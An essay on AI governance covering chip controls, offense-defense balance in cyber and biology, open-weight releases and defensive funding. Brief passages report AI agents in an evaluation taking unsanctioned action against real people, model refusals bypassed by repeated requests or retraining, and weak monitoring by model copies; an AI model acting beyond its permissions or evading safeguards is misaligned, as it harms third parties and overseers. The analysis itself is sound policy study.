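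Export controls on AI chips do not stop all smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Governments also change their minds about controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The controls were mainly meant to preserve an American lead, so a developer could not expect to regain access by improving its safety tests. A safety agreement would need to let developers regain access that way.

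Better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a capability, perhaps long enough to prepare defenses, but they probably can't prevent it indefinitely.

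### Making the laxest actors improve

Shipping shows how a coalition can enforce standards on outsiders. A ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety. Owners can forum shop by choosing a country with lenient inspectors. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities responded with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. The authorities share inspection results, and their inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. Ships under flags with poor records face more frequent inspections, and after repeated detentions a ship can lose access to ports across the region. The inspectors apply the main safety and pollution conventions even to ships from countries that never ratified them.

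Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008), in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, studied ships that Swedish authorities inspected between 1996 and 2001. Inspectors found 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Some of that drop may reflect owners repairing only what the inspector had listed, and fewer deficiencies don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Still, the drop is good evidence that inspections change how owners maintain their ships, even when the flag state does little.

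Ships that avoid strict ports escape this pressure. Since 2022 a "shadow fleet" of old tankers, often with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, has carried Russian oil to buyers outside the Western sanctions coalition. The *Pablo*, a similar tanker that was 26 years old and flew the flag of Gabon, exploded off Malaysia in 2023, leaving three of its crew missing.

Governments could use market access in the same way, by barring companies from selling or hosting models that haven't passed an accepted test. Like New York's RAISE Act, such a rule would have little influence on a developer that gives its model away or sells it only elsewhere. Someone could still use that model to attack a country that enforces the rule, because the attack wouldn't have to pass through a port.

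Banks give a coalition even more influence. The Group of Seven created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty and can't fine a country, but its members assess one another and publicly list places with weak controls. Banks then check transactions with those places more closely or avoid them. The FATF listed 23 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 it had removed all of them after they changed their laws or practices. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (International Monetary Fund, 2021) that being put on the current "gray list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its economic output.

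Stricter laws have done less to stop money laundering itself. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. In research for *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the rules by posing as consultants and emailing thousands of firms that set up companies. They asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, the usual targets of pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

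That result is a warning for any AI coalition, since the countries that write the rules may overlook their own laxity. Powerful countries are also harder to punish. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't blacklist the country, even though Ukraine had asked for that.

### Holdouts from a global treaty

A global treaty faces the weakest-link objection too, because states can stay out, withdraw, or cheat. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

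Requiring every state to agree creates another problem, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If twenty states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, so the most pessimistic state decides for everyone. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can likewise block its resolutions.

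The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by making it costly to stay out. Its members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and from 1990 they compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. This worked much better than the Kyoto Protocol, which left most countries free to do nothing. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book on global public goods, adds that the ozone treaty also had an easier task because cheap substitutes for the chemicals existed. A developer that gives up a dangerous but valuable model may have no comparable substitute.

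A treaty can make pressure on outsiders more effective by giving everyone the same rules to enforce. European port inspectors, for example, apply conventions negotiated through a UN agency, the International Maritime Organization. But the pressure comes from countries that control something the holdout needs. For AI, the United States controls more of what a holdout would need than any other country does, and China is trying to end its dependence on what the United States controls. If the lax developer is American or Chinese, the most effective pressure will probably have to come from its own government, with or without a treaty.

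## Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

The weakest-link objection is much weaker if defenders can contain the harm that one lax developer makes possible. That depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend, with a given technology, to offset what an attacker spends. If a hospital can offset $1 million of criminal spending with $100,000 of its own, the world can tolerate many people having the same AI model, and dispersed institutions have time to correct their mistakes. If the hospital needs $10 million, each new holder of the model adds danger that is expensive to remove, and the case for restricting access is much stronger.

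The advantage may shift over time. A new model might help attackers for a year while defenders repair old systems, and then help defenders permanently. Someone who expects defenders to win eventually can therefore still want strict limits on access today. The order matters a great deal for catastrophic risks, because an early disaster could outweigh everything defenders gain later.

### What the balance measures

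The concept of an offense-defense balance comes from military studies. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who said the theory had no accepted definition of the balance and no way to measure it.

Their answer works better for armies than for cyberattacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that writers on cyberattacks use "offense-defense balance" to mean relative spending, the extent of damage, the power to coerce, or difficulty. One of these measures can favor attackers while another favors defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, may fail in most of its attempts and still do far more damage than it spends. There is also less data on attackers, since companies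 know their security budgets but criminals don't publish theirs, and nobody counts the attacks that criminals considered and gave up.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance rather than "the" balance, because it depends on the attacker's goal, the kind of attack and who is involved. A bank and a rural clinic face different balances even if the same criminals attack both with the same model.

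Knowing whether AI favors attackers or defenders would not be enough to determine how dangerous the world is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and any wars they fight are still large. A very large offensive advantage makes war more likely but also shorter and cheaper. That last result offers little reassurance about AI, since an attack on a power grid can be easy to carry out and still cause large-scale damage.

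### Offense first, defense later

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more. An earlier definition of the offense-defense balance, by the security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones, implied that if $3 million of offense just beats $1 million of defense, then $6 million just beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a border wall to show why this can be wrong. A wall along half the border achieves little because the attacker goes around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. More investment on both sides first helps the attacker, who can exploit gaps in the defense, and later helps the defender, who closes them.

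Their model of software flaws has the same pattern. Suppose a program contains 100 unknown flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of them. Attackers find 100*x* flaws. Defenders have missed a share 1 − *x* of those, so the number that remain exploitable is

100*x*(1 − *x*).

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that every user installs every fix. If only 70% of users install each fix, the average user is exposed to 100*x*(1 − 0.7*x*) flaws that attackers know about.

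| Share of flaws each side finds | Exploitable flaws if everyone installs every fix | Average user's exposure if 70% install each fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 30 |

At *x* = 0.9, for instance, attackers know of 90 flaws. Defenders have missed 9 of these and fixed the other 81, but the average user hasn't installed 30% of the fixes, which leaves about 24 more flaws open, or about 33 in total. Raising *x* from 0.5 to 0.9 would cut exposure by almost two-thirds if users installed every fix, but it makes the average user slightly worse off if they install only 70%.

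The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the two sides search equally well and independently of each other, that nobody introduces new flaws, that defenders write a fix as soon as they find a flaw, and that all flaws are equally dangerous.

The result depends on the assumptions. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which favors defenders. With complete overlap at *x* = 0.9, attackers would know of no flaw that defenders had missed, although the average user would still be exposed to 27 because users don't install every fix. Defenders also benefit from a head start. If they have found 90% of the flaws by the time attackers have found 50%, only 5 remain exploitable, or about 18 for the average user when 70% install each fix. But if programmers add flaws in new code faster than anyone can find them, defenders never reach the favorable end of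 the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that automated flaw-finding had an ambiguous effect in the short run, and would decisively favor defense in the long run only if defenders could find most flaws and outpace the new ones.

Other models give less reason to expect defenders to come out ahead. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), defenders can start with an advantage and lose it as they invest more, because attackers' AI also erodes the defensive AI, and a larger investment gives attackers more to erode. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, by contrast, defenders permanently fix each flaw they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks, so a defender who removes one bottleneck can still fall behind because of the other.

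### What AI can do in cyberattacks

The clearest evidence is on offensive skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a cyber task would take a human expert and then checks whether a model can do it. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI reported that the length of task leading models completed with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. A few months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

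A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since advanced these capabilities further. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model's success rate on the easy challenges was 63%, compared with 14% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

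None of these results measures the balance between attackers and defenders, because the tests have no opponent. In AISI's simulations, the model starts with a foothold inside the network, no one is watching for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time are closer to a test of the balance. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 of them, in which defending agents patched 54% of the vulnerabilities while attacking agents gained initial access in 28%. But the defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant once they had to keep services running and stop every intrusion, as a hospital would. The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions.

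Defenders appear to have only a short head start over people using unrestricted tools. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The paper warns that open models may not repeat the latest jump as quickly. Price will deter few people who wait for open models, since one long simulated attack cost about $46 with the stronger open model and $85 with the closed models it was compared with.

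### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

AI is already helping defenders find large numbers of software flaws. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that the AI model Mythos Preview helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, though nobody disclosed how severe they were. The best evidence of what such discoveries achieve comes from Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which compares 13 large American organizations that received early access to the model with 267 Chinese firms that could not use it.

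Relative to the Chinese firms, the organizations with access more than doubled the flaws they disclosed and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. The number of published flaws found by their own staff rose from about 4 to about 32 per organization each month. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, however, disclosures rose by only about 40%, and that estimate is statistically weaker and covers only the first months.

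Mosk found no sign that companies took longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported, but his data cover only flaws already fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month. A long backlog of repairs could account for some of the gap.

The effect on attackers is less certain. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number they exploited did not change. Of the organizations' flaws disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the model arrived. The share fell because defenders had added many unexploited flaws to the total. Mosk calls the decline suggestive, and his data can't rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks.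 His result resembles the left end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where each side finds few of the flaws and they seldom find the same ones, so defenders can fix many flaws without taking many away from attackers. Before the model arrived, attackers had also probably prepared most of the exploits they used in the following months, so any benefit may take longer to appear.

Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes, and other data are discouraging. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations and found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in the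 19 years of Verizon's report. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the 2026 models existed, and Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

Attackers have been getting faster over the same period. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google estimates that the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. This means that attackers now first exploit a flaw, on average, a week before its patch is released. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority.

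These figures describe two problems that need different remedies. When attackers strike before a patch exists, only earlier discovery helps, and AI is good at finding flaws. When a patch has existed for six weeks, a better flaw-finder doesn't help an organization that hasn't installed the patch. Discovery is close to a best-shot good, because one capable company can find a flaw in a widely used program for everyone who runs it. Installation depends on each hospital and water company, and no central body or frontier developer can do it for all of them.

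*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organizations that invest in defense. Leading technology companies do, but many other organizations run old software with few security staff, and AI may also make them more attractive targets. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers used to ignore niche and custom systems because breaking into each one took too much skilled labor, and that AI agents remove this protection. Over the next few years, well-funded defenders will probably become safer and poorly funded ones less safe. An average across both groups would be a poor measure of the risk to a power grid, which may depend on the poorly funded defenders.

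### Biology

A biological attack requires physical work as well as knowledge, which has limited how much AI helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

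Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a modest effect. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. People with AI did get further through most of the steps, but participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

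The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it offers little reassurance about trained biologists or later models. AISI reports that frontier models now far surpass PhD-level experts on its biology questions and have made considerable progress on laboratory troubleshooting, though it cautions that knowledge alone is not enough for good laboratory support. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic, as the developer, stands to benefit from the second judgment, and no published trial has tested a 2026 model with novices in a laboratory.

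The stronger reason to worry about biology is that defense is slow. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be designed, tested in trials, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first vaccines to complete large trials reached the public in December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut this time to 100 days. An outbreak that doubles every week would still grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days if nothing else slowed it. Work on a vaccine also can't start until someone notices the disease, and surveillance that relies on doctors reporting unusual cases can't detect it until people are ill.

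AI could shorten the design stage, but it helps much less with the stages that involve factories and patients. The physical work that held back the novices in the trial also holds back defenders, who have far more of it to do because they may have to protect billions of people, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Better models may not close this gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence, but the delays in producing vaccines support the same conclusion. Letting a capability spread and relying on defenders to catch up is therefore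 much riskier in biology than in software.

### Persuasion and loss of control

Some writers extend the concept to other harms. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes influence operations, which try to sway public opinion covertly, and finds the overall balance between harmful and protective uses of AI unclear. Persuasion fits the concept poorly because people disagree about what counts as an attack. One voter may see manipulation where another sees ordinary campaigning, and a government that claims to be defending its citizens from manipulation may be suppressing dissent. Defenders also have no equivalent of a software patch. A correction may reach different people than the original claim did, and people who learn to distrust everything they read will believe fewer true messages as well as fewer false ones. Researchers can test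 in experiments whether AI changes people's minds, but they can't easily estimate how much spending on fact-checkers or education would offset the effect.

The idea of an offense-defense balance is harder to apply to loss of control over AI systems, because it assumes two sides that invest separately, and here the attacker is the developer's own system. Spending that makes the system more useful also makes it harder to contain. If the developer monitors it with copies of the same model, the copies may share its faults, in which case adding more of them gives little protection.

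Defenders can cause attacks through their own tests. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* says AI agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to learn what an attacker could do with them.

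## Can open models and defensive technology replace limits on access?

Governments can try to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands, or they can assume the capabilities will spread and help people withstand their misuse. Policy writers call the first approach nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, and the second resilience. Resilience suits polycentric governance because hospitals, software maintainers and city governments can each do part of the work without a common authority. Even its best-known advocates would still keep some limits on access.

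### What the advocates of resilience would still restrict

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that are better for defense than attack, as long as these don't give central authorities more power. The name is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and pocket air testers can detect it a day after scientists identify its genetic sequence. About 60% of people wear masks when a tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months. Buterin thinks free societies depend on such defenses, because people who can't protect themselves will eventually submit to someone who promises to protect them.

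AI safety researchers objected that such defenses might take decades to build, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism and proposed two restraints in response. One is liability, which would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their computers, but they would also be victims of the hack, and many could not pay the damages.

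The other restraint, for use if liability is not enough, is a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could exempt a favored company or army. This would put a powerful central switch inside a plan for decentralization. Since all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop the world's AI data centers. If each had an independent 5% chance per year of refusing by mistake, the chance of a needless shutdown would be

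1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% per year.

Requiring only two signatures would reduce this to about 0.7%, but a body that correctly saw a danger would then have to persuade another. Buterin considers both restraints temporary, because he expects a laptop to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats resilience as a complement to limits on access. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, other people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Limits on access act on the first two steps, and adaptation on the other three. To protect a power grid, for example, governments could make attackers easier to prosecute, operators could use AI to find and patch flaws, and hospitals could install backup generators. The paper still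 recommends that developers release frontier models in stages and let outsiders test them first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more skeptical of limits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If a society relies on keeping a model secret and someone leaks it, the society has few other defenses. Restricting development to a few companies would also leave many businesses dependent on the same models and exposed to the same flaws.

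Their later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives three signs that a restriction needs special justification: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider voluntary testing before release mild and export controls on chips modest. They object to licensing requirements for models and restrictions on open weights, both of which they think a serious nonproliferation policy would eventually need.

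As part of their case, Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that defenders benefited from having them freely available. The precedent is useful but incomplete, because the models in AISI's tests can plan and carry out whole attacks, which those earlier tools did not do. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that open releases and competing regulators, both of which they cautiously favor, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

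In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes restricting the most advanced models from restricting a fixed capability. She observes that the best model of the day gets more expensive to train, while any given level of performance gets cheaper to reproduce. A government that wanted to keep a fixed capability from terrorists would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where bombs need less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

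She would still delay open releases of dangerous capabilities and thinks chip controls could realistically limit how many companies train frontier models. She applies her argument only to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

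### How an adaptation buffer works

Toner calls the time defenders have to prepare an "adaptation buffer". For a model that can find serious software flaws, it would work as follows:

1. Tests of existing models give a clear forecast that the capability is coming, and the buffer begins.
2. A frontier developer builds the model and keeps its parameters private.
3. Defenders use the model to repair software. They also take precautions that need no AI, such as training utility staff and planning how to recover from an attack.
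4. An open-weight model reaches the same level, and attackers can use it without supervision.

If the forecast comes *f* months before the frontier model and the open-weight model follows *l* months after it, the buffer lasts *f* + *l* months. If defenders need *d* months, people are exposed for

*d* − (*f* + *l*) months.

If defenders get three months' warning, the lag is four months and the necessary work takes a year, they are exposed for five months. That gap would close if open developers waited two months longer and forecasters gave three more months' warning. Better forecasting is more attractive because it restricts nobody, but it helps only if people with the authority to spend money believe the forecast. The buffer can also end early if someone steals the model or, as Toner notes, discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

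### Is the buffer long enough?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. On a narrower test of reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months.

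The four-month average may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. Individual models can also take longer to match than the average. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 more than eight months later, though the margins of error on those scores overlap.

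For cyberattacks, AISI's estimate of four to seven months is more relevant. Newer results suggest that open models catch up in some cyber skills sooner than in others. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview appeared in April. But on a test involving 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

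A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many targets. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is about 88%. Real networks should be harder to attack than the simulation, but the buffer may end months earlier for weakly defended networks than for well-defended ones.

Some defenses take far longer than either lag. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that utilities were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for large power transformers. Industrial control equipment often stays in service for ten years or more.

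| Defensive task | Time it takes | Does it fit within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixing a flaw already under attack | 43 days (median) | Usually, if the organization acts |
| Developing a vaccine | About 11 months for COVID-19; the goal is 100 days | Only if developers meet the goal |
| Replacing a large transformer | 80 to 210 weeks | No |
| Replacing industrial control equipment | Often ten years or more | No |

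Work on a vaccine for a new disease can't start before the outbreak, so a buffer would help more with masks, air filters and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. The table presents software too favorably, given the slow patching in Verizon's data.

Defensive technology can therefore replace limits on access only where defenders can finish their work within the lag, which today means in well-maintained software. With a few extra months, operators of old industrial equipment can isolate the most exposed machines from the internet, but they can't replace them. In biology, the case for restricting the most dangerous capabilities remains strong, even if the restrictions will eventually fail.

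### The case for and against open weights

Outsiders can study an open-weight model in ways its developer might not allow, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this. AISI points out that users can also run the model privately, adapt it and keep using it after its developer has lost interest. Competition from open models also makes it harder for a few companies to decide what everyone else may do with AI. Hugging Face benefited from this in July, when it defended itself with a Chinese model because American ones were too restricted.

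The disadvantages come from the same lack of control. A closed developer can monitor its customers, ban criminals and repair failed safeguards, but an open developer permanently loses these options at release. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection afterward, because anyone with the parameters can usually train the refusals away. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusal. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks in the UK AISI and CAISI tests either. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a terrorist runs a model on local hardware, no company or inspector can notice.

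In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed weighing these arguments by asking how much an open model adds to the risk already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst first specifies the threat and assesses the existing risk and defenses, then looks for evidence that the model adds to that risk and considers how easily defenders could respond. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices made a similar comparison, since its control group could use the internet.

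This "marginal risk" test helps counter alarm about information already in libraries, but it works less well for a series of releases. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the attack is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Regulators could detect this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

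OpenAI applied a version of the test before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues reported that the altered model was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly better at biology than other open models. Testing the altered model was the right choice because criminals would not use the safe version. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the method can't account for better training techniques invented after the release.

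Researchers have also looked for safeguards that survive tampering. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models, so the models never learned it. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the missing text, and their other abilities showed no obvious decline. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because a model trained without material on software flaws would be a poor programmer. AISI thinks a combination of safeguards could meaningfully reduce the risk, though no current method guarantees safety.

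### Early access for defenders

Frontier developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and offered it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The flaws Anthropic reported included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

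These choices made sense if the aim was to protect the most people per participant. A hospital outside the program still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it gains nothing for its old scanners or custom records system, which perhaps no partner has examined. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are among those still poorly defended. Chinese companies could not use the model, even though people in many countries run those companies' software.

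OpenAI took a somewhat broader approach. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes its "trusted access" program and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to allow more defensive security work. OpenAI said it would extend the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests in its released form, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen some cyber safeguards through its Daybreak program. Verifying more people gives smaller defenders access, but it also gives criminals more chances to get in under a false identity.

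In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Anthropic's restrictions kept much out of reach. He notes that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale when AISI found it comparable to Mythos, and that the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He adds that Mythos was so expensive to run that Anthropic probably could not have offered it widely, and that hinting at undisclosed capabilities helped the company's valuation. Aisle's result is weaker evidence, because a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced where it is. But the availability of GPT-5.5 is a serious problem for the strategy, since a head start requires every frontier developer to hold back.

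Early access also depends on the judgment of the company that owns the model. Anthropic decided who counted as a defender of important software, and organizations it turned down had no regulator or court to appeal to. The company could also withdraw access later or favor its best customers. A second developer with a similar program offers some protection, because defenders can apply there too. Governments could add more protection by requiring developers to reserve places for utilities and hospitals, and by letting an independent body choose who fills them.

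### Who pays for shared defenses?

Access to a model is of limited use to a defender who can't afford to run it. Willison discusses an argument by the writer Drew Breunig that security now depends mainly on spending. AISI found that Mythos Preview carried out more successful attacks the longer it ran, so on Breunig's argument a defender must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The argument assumes that there are always more flaws to find, which may be wrong for small, stable programs.

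If Breunig is right, sharing software saves a lot of money. Suppose attackers will spend $200,000 searching any program for flaws, and defenders must match them. If 10,000 companies each write their own program, they must spend $2 billion in total. If they all use one open-source library, the same protection costs $200,000, or $20 each. But attackers will spend more to find a flaw that would expose 10,000 companies, and each company has a reason to let the others pay for the defense.

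Buterin regards this funding problem as central to d/acc, because technology that nobody controls is hard to sell. He has promoted quadratic funding, in which a sponsor tops up small donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only $100. The formula rewards broad support, but one person can exploit it by posing as many donors. Buterin accepts another criticism, that donors tend to favor visible applications over the obscure software libraries those applications depend on.

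In his newer idea, "deep funding", jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two libraries contributed more to a particular program. Competing AI models estimate the answers to the many questions jurors don't have time for, and the system gives more weight to the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers. This might direct money to neglected software more accurately, but someone still has to provide the money.

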